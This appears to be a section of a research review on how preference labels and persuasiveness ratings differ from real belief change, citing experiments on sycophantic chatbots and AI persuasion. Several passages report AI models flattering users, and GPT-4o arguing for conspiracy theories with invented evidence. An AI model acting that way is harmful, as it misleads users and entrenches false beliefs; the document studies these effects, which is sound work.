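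The scores in the Bradley–Terry formula can come from either way of judging. In the partial return model of preference, a section's score is the number of points gained within it. A's score is then 2 higher than B's, and the formula predicts that people will choose A 88% of the time. In the regret model, a section's score is the negative of the number of points lost through poor decisions. A's score is then 4 lower than B's, and the formula predicts that people will choose A only about 2% of the time. Because the two models can predict opposite choices, a developer who assumes the wrong one will misread the labels.

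Three groups of nine people judged the same pairs, and each group saw a different question:

- "Which path do you prefer?" (the control group)
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

Labels from people asked about immediate outcomes fitted the partial-return model significantly better than the control group's labels did. The question about decision-making moved labels towards the regret model, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a follow-up with ten people per group and a game that included chance, the researchers tried to steer people towards a third model by asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The question had no significant effect in that direction and instead moved labels towards the regret model.

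The effects and the groups were small. But all the participants had learned the same point values, so the result suggests that people who value the same things can give different labels when the question changes. The result does not apply directly to chatbots, because their training mostly uses single replies, for which these particular models of preference hardly differ. Wu cites research on human feedback in which simple changes in wording or display also shifted raters' preferences.

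### Why people chose a sycophantic chatbot

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 500 Americans each described a personal situation they wanted advice on and discussed it briefly with three versions of the same OpenAI model. A sycophantic version affirmed the user's views, a neutral one presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and a challenging one questioned the user's reasoning. Participants knew them only as Models A, B and C, in random order. They then picked the one they would most want to continue talking to, which is close to answering "Which do you like?"

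The sycophantic version received 54.6% of the votes, compared with about a third if participants had picked at random. People who chose it were more likely than the others to say it had understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging version to say it was the easiest to talk to. They did not differ significantly from the others in how often they said their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging version were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

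Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that people preferred the sycophantic AI because it made them feel understood, not because of the quality of its advice. The comparison supports the slightly weaker claim that useful advice does not explain why people chose it over the other two AIs, since people who chose the other two cited useful advice about as often. Some people who chose the sycophantic AI probably did value its advice.

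Another of their experiments fits this reading. They had 391 people discuss a situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral version and rate the support they received. The sycophantic version scored higher on emotional support, recognizing the person's strengths and giving certainty, but not significantly higher on practical advice or new perspectives.

The same project suggests that people can like a chatbot without being well served by it. Over three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal topics with one of the three versions or were in a group without a chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic version found the conversations more helpful than those who used the neutral one, but were less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a 7-point scale). The difference is small, but a rater judging what would serve these users might have chosen differently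 from the users.

A preference for the sycophantic version doesn't show that people adopted its claims. Participants in the choice experiment said which chatbot they wanted to continue with and why, but they weren't asked whether they now found any claim more credible. Someone may enjoy talking to a flattering chatbot but discount everything it says about them.

### Labels with no preference behind them

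Some preference labels come from a language model and don't record any person's preference. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a family of reward models, used language models to label additional pairs of replies, giving them a few labelled examples and nearly the same guideline as its human raters. Such a label can be correct by the guideline even if nobody liked either reply.

Ghafouri and colleagues base their doubts about human labels on a finding from public opinion research. Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times and found that many had answered almost at random. People without an opinion often give one anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Annotators can do the same when a labelling form requires them to choose.

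Ghafouri and colleagues sort labels and ratings into four categories. To illustrate the categories, they searched PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies, and found 44 cases in which a person rated an identical reply more than once and gave scores that differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

| Category | What lies behind the rating | Example of one person's scores | Share of the 44 cases |
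|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, only a wish to complete the task | An ordinary greeting: 10, 50 and 100 | 57% |
| Constructed preference | A judgement made on the spot, which depends on what stands out | A noncommittal answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 32% |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion or carelessness | A reply that merely repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | 9% |
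| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps an unsettled one | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 | 2% |

The percentages do not describe ratings in general, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected only cases where the scores disagreed, which excluded stable preferences. They also assigned the categories by their own judgement. It is unclear how common such disagreements are. In their main analysis, 136 of 683 pairs with nearly identical prompts (20%) were inconsistent, but the replies differed in more than half of the 136, and a person may reasonably score different replies differently. In an appendix check with a much larger pool of pairs, the rate was about 55%.

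Their figures on harm come from PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI would be. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across three such pairs, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues then divided the raters into a more consistent and a less consistent half. The consistent half rated requests as more harmful, by 13 points on average, so the inconsistency did not simply cancel out. Excluding the less consistent raters flipped 18.6% of majority verdicts. In the appendix's simulated panels of five raters, 17 verdicts flip with only consistent raters and 11 flip with only inconsistent ones. The verdict on a request whose average rating is near the cut-off can easily flip whichever half is kept, so a flip does not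 prove that the excluded ratings were meaningless.

The measure of consistency is also open to question. It counts a rater as inconsistent if her ratings vary a lot among requests on the same theme, such as privacy, compared with the variation in her ratings overall. But the ratings of someone who carefully distinguishes trivial invasions of privacy from serious ones would also vary a lot, so some of the raters it counts as inconsistent may have made finer distinctions.

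Ghafouri and colleagues concede that comparing two concrete replies can be more direct than answering an abstract question, and that raters probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better. If one reply explains the case for a smoking ban and the other digresses into the history of tobacco, most raters will know which they prefer. The researchers doubt the labels raters give on questions about values, such as which of two competent replies treats smokers more fairly.

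Labels without a preference behind them do less damage if they are purely random. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models a rater who is committed with probability $\theta$ and otherwise labels at random. If a committed rater chooses reply A with probability *p*, and random labels split evenly, then

$$P(\text{label favours A}) = \theta p + \frac{1 - \theta}{2}.$$

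Suppose committed raters choose the long reply about the smoking ban 88% of the time, but only 60% of labels come from them. The other 40% are guesses, split evenly between the two replies. The long reply then wins 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.5, or about 73% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the guesses halve the score difference between the replies from about 2 to about 1, though the long reply still wins more often. From the 73% alone, a developer cannot tell whether all the raters have a mild preference or some have a strong one and the rest are guessing.

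Constructed preferences can bias the result as well as weaken it. If headers are the most noticeable difference between two replies, many raters may independently base their judgement on them, and the labels will show a clear majority for the reply with headers. Adding raters would only make that majority look more certain.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing raters some items again after a delay. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a labelling budget of $5,000. Raters who guess would often contradict themselves, but repetition would not reveal a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting", because her labels would stay the same.

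## Judging a message persuasive is not being persuaded

Suppose a researcher asks Clara how persuasive the reply in favour of a smoking ban was, and she gives it 8 out of 10. Her answer measures perceived persuasiveness, which is how convincing she finds the message, whether or not it changed her beliefs. Like approval, this is a judgement of the text. Researchers still often use it as a stand-in for belief change because it takes only a few questions after reading, with no control group or earlier measurement.

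Perceived persuasiveness also differs from approval. Clara might prefer the other reply because she expects the reply to win over many readers with a misleading story about a sick child. If a student asked for a neutral summary, Clara might choose one that would persuade nobody.

### What a rating of persuasiveness asks

Most of the research comes from health campaigns, whose designers show draft advertisements to members of the intended audience and run the ones that score best. They usually call this score perceived message effectiveness. *Perceived communication effectiveness in implementation strategies* quotes a definition of it as an estimate of how favourably recipients will evaluate a message's persuasive potential. By that definition, a rating predicts how other people will judge the message, not whether they will change their minds.

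Participants in *Tailored Cigarette Warning Messages* rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that a message discouraged them from wanting to smoke, made them concerned about the health effects, and made smoking seem unpleasant. To answer accurately, a reader would have to know how she would have felt about smoking without the message, which she cannot observe. Someone who has always found smoking disgusting might agree with all three statements after reading a message that had no effect on her.

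Other questions ask about a message's impact without saying on whom. Dillard and Ye (2008), in *The perceived effectiveness of persuasive messages*, studied how 155 students and 100 other people made such judgements. Most had more than one person or group in mind, and whom they had in mind depended on the message and the rater. Those who thought of more people or groups also gave higher ratings. If Clara thinks of smokers, parents and herself while Ben thinks only of himself, a rating of 8 may therefore mean something different from each of them.

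Some persuasiveness scales include items about liking the message. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested whether a pop-up warning weakens political advertisements that match the reader's personality. In three experiments with 432 to 669 people each, participants rated advertisements on statements that included "Overall, I like this ad" and "I would click on this link after seeing the ad". The matched advertisements scored higher with or without the warning, and Carrella and colleagues concluded that they were more persuasive. The ratings show that participants judged the matched advertisements more favourably, but not that anyone's political views changed.

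### Ratings and attitudes in health campaigns

Carrella and colleagues defend their measure by citing studies that link ratings to real effects. The best-known evidence of this kind is a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies) by Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*. Across 40 results, they found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people judged a message to be and their attitude towards what it advocated.

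A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and one of 0.41 means that the ratings account for about 17% of the variation in attitudes (0.41 squared). The figure includes a correction for imprecise measurement. Random errors in two questionnaires make the correlation between them look weaker than it is, so researchers divide the observed figure by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{q_1 q_2}}.$$

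If both questionnaires had a reliability of 0.8 (an invented figure), an observed correlation of 0.33 would become 0.41.

Dillard, Weber and Vail considered this good support for using ratings to test draft messages, but they left open what causes the correlation. An attitude measured after reading also depends on what the reader thought before. Suppose Ana's support for a smoking ban was 95 before she read a message in favour of it. She rated the message highly, and her support is now 96. She contributes to a positive correlation between ratings and attitudes, although the message raised her support by only one point.

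A companion paper, *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* (2007), reported five studies of 119 to 237 people. The researchers compared how well two causal diagrams fitted the data. In one, judging a message effective leads to persuasion, while in the other, being persuaded leads people to judge the message effective. The first fitted better in all five studies. But such comparisons cannot easily rule out a common cause. A reader's earlier opinion is an obvious candidate because it could raise both her rating and her later attitude.

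### O'Keefe's objection

These correlations show that people who rate a message highly tend to hold the attitude it recommends. Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher, thinks they are the wrong evidence for a campaign designer, who wants to know which of two messages will persuade the audience more.

In the following invented example, three people read message A about a smoking ban and three others read message B. Each row lists the readers in the same order, so the person who gave A a 9 moved 6 points.

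| | Ratings out of 10 | Average rating | Points moved towards the ban | Average movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 9, 8, 7 | 8 | 6, 4, 2 | 4 |
| Message B | 8, 7, 6 | 7 | 8, 6, 4 | 6 |

Among the readers of each message, those who gave a higher rating moved more. Across all six people, the correlation between rating and movement is 0.45, slightly above the figure in the meta-analysis. But a designer who chose the higher-rated message would choose A, which moved people less. The correlation across people does not show which message has the higher average effect. Message B could have moved all its readers 4 points more or 4 points less without changing how readers ranked within each group.

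In 2018, O'Keefe tested whether persuasiveness ratings identify the more effective message, using 151 pairs of messages for which earlier studies had measured both ratings and actual effects. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58% of pairs, which he reported as not significantly different from the 50% expected from guessing. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between messages' rankings by rating and by effect was −0.05.

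Ratings could still be useful despite the 58% result. If the 151 comparisons were independent, the margin of error would run from about 50% to 66%, so ratings might do somewhat better than a coin toss. The messages in a pair may also have differed little in their effects. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 design choices, such as telling a story instead of giving an argument without one. For a typical design choice, the average difference in persuasiveness corresponded to a correlation of only about 0.10. When two messages are that close, chance partly determines which one does better in an experiment, so even a good method of prediction would often be wrong.

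People's attitudes after reading a message seem to predict its effect on behaviour better than their ratings of the message do. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compared the effects of 22 message variations in 317 studies and found that differences in persuasiveness were very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. So the designer of an anti-smoking message may learn more by asking readers what they think of smoking than what they think of the message. But in the petition experiments with chatbots, effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on attitudes.

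O'Keefe suggests that ratings may reflect the reader more than the message. Suppose a smoker who has already set a date to quit finds an anti-smoking advertisement convincing and quits, while a committed smoker finds it stupid and keeps smoking. Ratings would then predict who quits even if the advertisement had no effect on anyone. Several studies fit this account. Smokers who had tried to quit before tended to rate anti-smoking advertisements higher, and people who had received the HPV vaccine gave higher ratings to messages promoting it.

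### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the ratings cite a randomised trial by Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues (2024), *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness*. Over three weeks, 1,514 American adolescents watched either advertisements against vaping or control videos. At the first visit, the advertisements received higher ratings than the control videos. At the last visit, the adolescents who had watched the advertisements were less susceptible to vaping than the control group. Ratings at the first visit also predicted susceptibility at every later visit.

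O'Keefe's account of readiness to change cannot explain the advertisements' higher average ratings, because random assignment spread the adolescents who were ready to change across both groups. In this trial, the more effective material did receive higher ratings. But distinguishing a campaign against vaping from control videos is an easy test. Designers need to choose between two advertisements against vaping, and the trial doesn't show that the higher-rated one would be more effective.

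Ma and colleagues also found a difference between ratings of whether an advertisement might influence behaviour and ratings of how well it would get people to take in its message. Statistically, the first accounted for the whole effect of the advertisements on susceptibility, and the second for only a small part. Nobody assigned the ratings at random, so an adolescent's earlier attitude could explain part of this link. But it makes sense that ratings predict persuasion better when the question asks about influence on behaviour. A general verdict on quality, which is closer to what a preference label records, would then predict persuasion less well.

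### Rating evidence as weak and moving towards it anyway

If ratings partly reflect what readers already think, people on opposite sides of an issue should rate the same message differently. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, tested this with 48 undergraduates, some who supported capital punishment and some who opposed it. Each read about two supposed studies, one that seemed to show that the death penalty deters crime and one that seemed to show the opposite. Both sides found the study that confirmed their belief more convincing and judged its methods more favourably, a pattern psychologists call biased assimilation.

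PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* describes more recent experiments in which an argument's agreement with the reader's beliefs influenced its rating about three times as much as its quality did. The result was the same whether participants stated their beliefs before or after rating the arguments.

Lord and colleagues also concluded that mixed evidence drives the two sides further apart, because each side accepts the half it likes. Their participants said their views had shifted in line with their ratings. But a report of one's own shift is another judgement, and a person who finds a study convincing may infer that it strengthened her view. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found strong biased assimilation in four studies, and it correlated with reported attitude change. On capital punishment, the reported changes again showed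 the two sides moving apart. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* distinguished between people who moved from a moderate to a more extreme position and people who started out neutral and formed a view. After mixed evidence, people did move to more extreme positions, but infrequently.

Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, tested whether people move away from information they dislike. They ran three large survey experiments, two with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and one with a nationally representative sample. One repeated the study by Lord and colleagues. They found no evidence of backlash, even under conditions that, in theory, should favour it. In all three experiments, the effects were in the direction of the information. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* corrects eight mistakes in the published article, including a wrong table, none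 of which affects this conclusion. Coppock (2022), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, draws on a series of randomised experiments to argue that supporters of opposing parties update their views roughly in parallel when they receive the same information.

There may be exceptions. In *Confronting core issues*, researchers asked people about the political issues they cared about most and had GPT-3 write counter-arguments for each person. Participants' views became more extreme only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic.

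Someone who reasons perfectly by Bayes' theorem can judge a study weak and still move towards its conclusion. In an invented example, Dora has a credence of 0.9 that the death penalty deters murder, and Emil has a credence of 0.1. Both read a study that finds no deterrent effect. Before reading it, both think such a study has an 80% chance of being sound. A sound study always gets the right answer, and an unsound one gets it right half the time.

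| | Dora | Emil |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in deterrence before reading | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Credence in deterrence after reading | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Probability that the study is sound, before reading | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Probability that the study is sound, after reading | 0.44 | 0.88 |

Dora thinks the study is more likely flawed than sound, because its result conflicts with something she had good reason to believe. Emil thinks it is very probably sound. Yet her credence in deterrence falls by 40 points and his by about 9. Measured in odds, they move equally far, because the odds each gives to deterrence fall by a factor of nine.

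Real readers may discount unwelcome evidence more than Bayes' theorem allows. But the example shows that someone who disagrees with a message can rate it low even though it changed her belief, and that someone who already agrees can rate it high even though her belief barely changed.

### When an AI shares the user's opinion

Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, measured both ratings and opinion change after conversations with an AI. They recruited a representative sample of 1,000 people in the UK and gave each person one of five topics, such as space exploration or higher taxes on the rich. Participants then

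1. stated how far they agreed with four claims about the topic, which together gave a score with 0 as neutral,
2. discussed the topic for three to five minutes with a version of OpenAI's GPT-5, which the researchers had randomly told to argue for or against and to act like an extrovert or an introvert,
3. rated the AI's persuasiveness, competence, trustworthiness and warmth, and their own satisfaction with it, and
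4. responded to the four claims again.

The more strongly participants favoured or opposed the proposal at the start, the more persuasive they found the AI that argued their side. Ratings of trust, competence, warmth and satisfaction followed the same pattern, so perceived persuasiveness behaved much like a measure of approval. The AI's personality made no difference to how persuasive participants found it or to how much their opinions changed.

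Opinion change followed the opposite pattern. On average, participants moved about 0.2 points towards the AI's side, but they moved further when the AI disagreed with them. Eder and colleagues report coefficients of 0.19 for the AI that argued for the proposal and 0.10 for the one that argued against it, with confidence intervals of −0.25 to −0.13 and −0.04 to 0.17. The first interval does not contain its coefficient, and the second includes zero, which does not fit the reported p-value of 0.001. Both discrepancies look like misplaced minus signs, because −0.19 is the midpoint of the first interval and 0.10 is close to the midpoint of 0.04 to 0.17.

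Part of the pattern could also come from regression to the mean. As in the smoking experiment, people whose first answer is unusual for them tend to return to their usual one. A control group would show how large this effect is, but everyone in this experiment talked to an AI about their topic.

Suppose two participants usually score 0.9 but both score 1.0 at the start, and each one's AI then moves them 0.2 points towards its own side. The participant whose AI agrees with her ends at 1.1, so she appears to have moved 0.1 points towards it. The participant whose AI disagrees with him ends at 0.7, so he appears to have moved 0.3 points. The disagreeing AI looks three times as persuasive, even though both had the same effect.

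More generally, if *x* is a person's first score, $\bar{x}$ the average first score, and $\rho$ the correlation between two answers with no conversation in between, random variation alone produces

$$\text{expected change} = -(1 - \rho)(x - \bar{x}),$$

provided that scores are equally spread out both times. The coefficients in the study seem to be slopes of this kind, because their intervals are too narrow for ordinary correlations in groups of about 500. If so, random variation alone could explain both of them. A slope of 0.15 lies within both intervals once the signs are corrected, and it would arise if $\rho$ were 0.85. That is a plausible value for a questionnaire with four items, although people who remember their first answers would repeat them more closely, which would leave less of the pattern for random variation to explain.

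Eder and colleagues considered a different explanation, that people who already agreed with the AI couldn't agree any more strongly. They think this is unlikely to be the main explanation, because only 3% of participants had reached the end of the scale. But that check covers only participants who couldn't move any further, and someone just short of the end can still move only slightly towards it and much further away from it. The check also doesn't address regression to the mean, which affects people well inside the scale.

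The experiment therefore gives weak evidence that an AI is more persuasive when it disagrees with the user, but better evidence that ratings are a poor guide to persuasion. If the difference in opinion change were entirely due to random variation, the agreeing and disagreeing AIs would have been equally persuasive, yet participants rated the agreeing one as more persuasive. The ratings could be right only if random variation had reversed the true difference. Participants also rated the AI just before they gave their opinions again, so any wish to appear consistent should have brought the two measures closer together.

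Regression to the mean also doesn't explain the average movement of 0.2 points. The researchers assigned the AI's side at random, so random variation moved about as many participants away from the AI as towards it. Some of the movement could still be a demand effect.

### OpenAI's ChangeMyView evaluation

AI developers have also used perceived persuasiveness to assess how dangerous their models are. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), a safety report on its o1 model, describes an evaluation based on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum. People post opinions there, for example that guests should take their shoes off by default, and others try to change their minds. A poster who changes their view awards the successful reply a "delta". A delta is a self-report, but it reports a change in the poster's own opinion.

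OpenAI measured how persuasive people judged its models' replies to be, not whether the replies changed anyone's view. It collected posts and persuasive replies that people had written to them, then had its models reply to the same posts. Human evaluators read a post with one of the replies and graded the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. From 3,000 such grades, OpenAI estimated the probability that a randomly chosen model reply would score higher than a randomly chosen human reply. It was about 80–90% for o1 and three other models. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* reports the same range for a later model, using the same procedure.

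The evaluation therefore measured how persuasive graders judged the replies to be, although OpenAI describes it as an attempt to measure persuasiveness directly. The graders had not written the posts, and some may never have held the opinion that the replies attacked. Their own opinions probably did not favour either the models or the human repliers, since both argued against the same posts. But O'Keefe's objection applies in full, because OpenAI compared messages by their ratings, and a well-organised, fluent reply could earn a 5 without being any better at changing the poster's mind.

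OpenAI's broader conclusion may still have been right, though the grades alone could not have established it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* later measured attitudes and found AI more persuasive than experts, but it tested conversations and used newer models.

In another test, OpenAI showed people two short political messages by different models, both supporting the same side, and asked which was more persuasive. A version of o1 without safety restrictions won 47.1% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, while the o3-mini report gives o1 a 53.3% win rate over GPT-4o, perhaps because the versions differed. These choices have the same form as preference labels, and OpenAI describes the participants as rating which message they "prefer". Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 47.1% win rate puts o1's score 0.12 below GPT-4o's, but that difference would be the same whether both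 messages had changed many readers' minds or none.

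## Experiments that measured both belief change and approval

In the experiment by Eder and colleagues, participants rated an AI that shared their opinion higher than one that opposed it, although the agreeing AI moved their opinions no further. Other researchers have also asked the same people about both their beliefs and their view of the AI. Their results partly conflict, and depend heavily on which kind of belief change they counted and which versions of the AI they compared.

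### Arguing for a conspiracy theory or against it

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. In the first, 1,092 participants

1. named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and gave their reasons for believing and doubting it,
2. rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true (only people between 25 and 75 could continue),
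3. discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue either for the theory or against it and permission to invent evidence,
4. rated their confidence again, and
5. rated the AI.

The researchers assigned the AI's side at random and used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Average confidence started at 55. It rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it, and these two effects did not differ significantly in size. Three of the ratings did differ:

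| Rating | Scale | AI arguing for the theory | AI arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of its arguments | 1 to 5 | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| New information | 1 to 10 | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| Collaborative, not adversarial | −2 to 2 | 0.83 | 0.41 |

Participants found the two AIs about equally unbiased. Their trust in AI in general rose in both groups, but slightly more when the AI had argued for the theory.

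Ratings of argument strength come close to measuring perceived persuasiveness, while ratings of collaboration are closer to measuring approval. Costello and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the collaboration ratings. Participants had picked theories they half believed, so the AI challenged their judgement when it argued against a theory and affirmed their judgement when it argued for one.

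The AI that argued for the theories was rated higher but was less accurate. Another AI system checked the factual claims each side made for its position and judged 26.5% of the claims for the theories to be false, compared with 11.8% of the claims against them. Participants rated the AI before they learned that it might have lied. Those who had heard the case for a theory then had a second conversation, in which ordinary GPT-4o corrected the false claims. Their confidence in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation.

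The second experiment repeated the first with the ordinary version of GPT-4o, which promoted conspiracy theories just as readily. Participants' confidence in the theory rose by 11.9 points when the AI argued for it and fell by 12.9 when the AI argued against it. They again gave the AI arguing for the theory better ratings on strength, new information and collaboration.

The claim that belief moved by similar amounts in both directions needs qualifying because there was no control group. It was omitted because in earlier experiments of this kind, people who discussed something unrelated hardly changed their beliefs. Random assignment ensures that the 25.7-point gap between the two groups in the first experiment came from the AI, but dividing that gap into 13.6 up and 12.1 down assumes that confidence wouldn't have drifted without it. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) did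 include a control group, whose belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 1.4 points. The same drift here would make the AI's effects about 15.0 points up and 10.7 down. The drift here was probably smaller, since that control group started at around 80 and had more room to fall back.

Large changes of mind were also more common when the AI argued against the theory, which the averages don't show. In that condition, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points towards the AI's side, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory. By this measure, the AI with the worse ratings was more persuasive.

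One sentence in the paper reports that a combined rating across all four experiments was 0.23 standard deviations higher for the AI arguing against the theory, counting only conversations in which the AI followed its instructions. The abstract and discussion state the opposite. Both could be true only if the last two experiments favoured the AI arguing against the theory by more than twice as much as the first two favoured the AI arguing for it. A reversed sign would be a simpler explanation. Until someone resolves the conflict, the separate results from the first two experiments are the safer evidence.

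### What people would post

Believing a claim also differs from being willing to repeat it in public. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues had 1,272 participants write a social media post about their conspiracy theory before talking with one of four newer AI models, and another afterward. Participants rated how likely they would be to share each post, but for ethical reasons nobody published anything. Five language models classified each post by whether it supported the theory.

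When the AI argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2. Arguing for the theory had much less effect. Willingness to post in support rose by 8.8 points with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and by 8.5 with xAI's Grok 4, though neither increase was quite statistically significant. It did not change significantly with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It fell by 20.8 points with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, because that model usually argued against the theory despite its instructions.

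Yet Claude and Grok raised belief by 23.2 and 20.9 points when arguing for a theory, at least as much as they lowered it when arguing against it (17.1 and 18.5). Many people therefore became more confident in a theory without becoming willing to say so publicly. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful when they might spread something false, and cite research showing that spreading falsehoods can damage a person's reputation. Even among participants whose belief had not moved towards the AI's side, the AI changed posts more when it argued against the theory than when it argued for it.

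### An AI with instructions to be objective

Unlike an AI that argues for a conspiracy theory, chatbots usually don't take a fixed side. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) varied how readily the AI agreed with the user. In the study, 200 Americans discussed three proposals with a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini: stronger content moderation on social media, a standard four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics. Before and after each discussion, participants rated their agreement with the proposal and their confidence in that opinion on five-point scales. Afterwards they also rated the AI.

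Each participant talked to one of four versions, which differed only in their instructions:

- The objective version judged claims on their merits and held its position unless the user gave it a reason to change.
- The ordinary version had no special instructions.
- The mildly sycophantic version affirmed the user's view before it gently raised any concern.
- The strongly sycophantic version never told users they were wrong.

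A separate test confirmed that the instructions worked. After a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, the objective version still gave the right one 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one.

Participants nevertheless rated the objective version lowest. On five-point scales, it scored 0.71 to 0.81 points below the other versions for treating their view with respect, and 0.47 to 0.64 points below them for satisfaction. On trust, it scored 0.52 points below the ordinary version. The ordinary version's ratings did not differ significantly from those of the sycophantic versions.

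Whether the objective version also had a different effect on opinions depends on which change one counts:

| Version | Any change of opinion | Moved further from neutral | Became less confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 36.1% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| Ordinary | 37.7% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 35.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 38.9% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

The first column shows hardly any difference, so by that measure ratings and opinion change did not change together. With only about 150 discussions per version, though, a real difference of ten percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed.

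Counting how many opinions changed also ignores the direction of change. Suppose ten people discuss the plastics ban with each of two AIs. After talking to the first AI, four people favour the ban by one step more, and after talking to the second, four favour it by one step less. Opinions changed in 40% of discussions with each AI, but the average signed change, which counts increases in support as positive and decreases as negative, is +0.4 for the first and −0.4 for the second.

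Naveed and Fain did find a difference in signed change. Compared with the ordinary version, the objective version moved participants 0.36 points towards disagreeing with the proposal. If most participants favoured the proposals at the start, the objective version may have weakened some of their opinions, or the ordinary version may have strengthened them. This is consistent with the second column of the table, where about half of the changes with the objective version were away from neutral, compared with 68–78% for the other versions. But Naveed and Fain caution that moving towards disagreement is not necessarily moving away from one's original position, and it isn't the same as moving towards the truth.

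The results differed again for loss of confidence. After adjusting for the topic and participants' initial views, Naveed and Fain estimate that the odds of losing confidence were about five times as high with the objective version as with the ordinary one (confidence interval 1.9 to 13.6). However, the overall comparison of the four versions narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of outcomes tested. Somewhat unexpectedly, the strongly sycophantic version had the second-highest rate of lost confidence. Average confidence rose by 0.38 points across all discussions, with no significant difference between versions.

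None of these measures shows whether people adopted what the AI said. The AI had no assigned side, so a participant who came to oppose the plastics ban may have been following its arguments or rejecting them. It is also unclear why participants rated the objective version lower. That version was instructed to be direct, brief and sparing with praise, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they cannot tell whether participants disliked being disagreed with or disliked its tone.

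### When approval and conviction rise together

Naveed and Fain summarise two other experiments in which people trusted and preferred sycophantic AI responses, and the responses made them surer of their own views. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied conflicts between people, such as a quarrel with a friend. Naveed and Fain report that participants also became less willing to repair the relationship. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, studied political conversations, and there they report that participants' attitudes also became more extreme.

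In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) describe both sets of results more cautiously. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with one designed to be the opposite, rather than with no AI, so the difference could arise because the sycophantic AI raised people's confidence, because the other one lowered it, or both. In the political experiments, on four polarised issues, ordinary chatbots did not affect attitudes, but explicitly sycophantic or disagreeable ones sometimes did.

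These findings seem to conflict with those on conspiracy theories, where the AI with better ratings was not significantly more persuasive. But the researchers were counting different things. The belief shift that Wu and colleagues calculated, $a \cdot (x_p - x_i)$, is movement towards the AI's side, with $a$ equal to 1 or −1 depending on that side. If $u$ is 1 or −1 in the same way for the person's own initial view, then

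$$\text{movement towards one's own side} = u \cdot (x_p - x_i).$$

When the AI agrees with the user, $a$ equals $u$ and the two measures are the same. When it disagrees, they have opposite signs.

Suppose two AIs discuss a smoking ban with people whose support is at 70. One agrees with them and their support rises to 80, while the other disagrees and their support falls to 60. The AIs were equally persuasive, because each moved people 10 points towards its own side. But conviction, meaning how strongly people hold their original view, rose 10 points with the agreeing AI and fell 10 points with the other. If people also prefer the AI that agrees with them, approval will rise with conviction and be unrelated to persuasion in the same data.

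Costello and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the AI's side, and they selected participants who had no firm view for the AI to strengthen. Experiments on extremity and certainty measure whether people come to hold their own view more firmly. A sycophantic AI can therefore win approval and make people more certain of their views without being any more persuasive than an AI that argues back.

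### Extra sycophancy that nobody wanted

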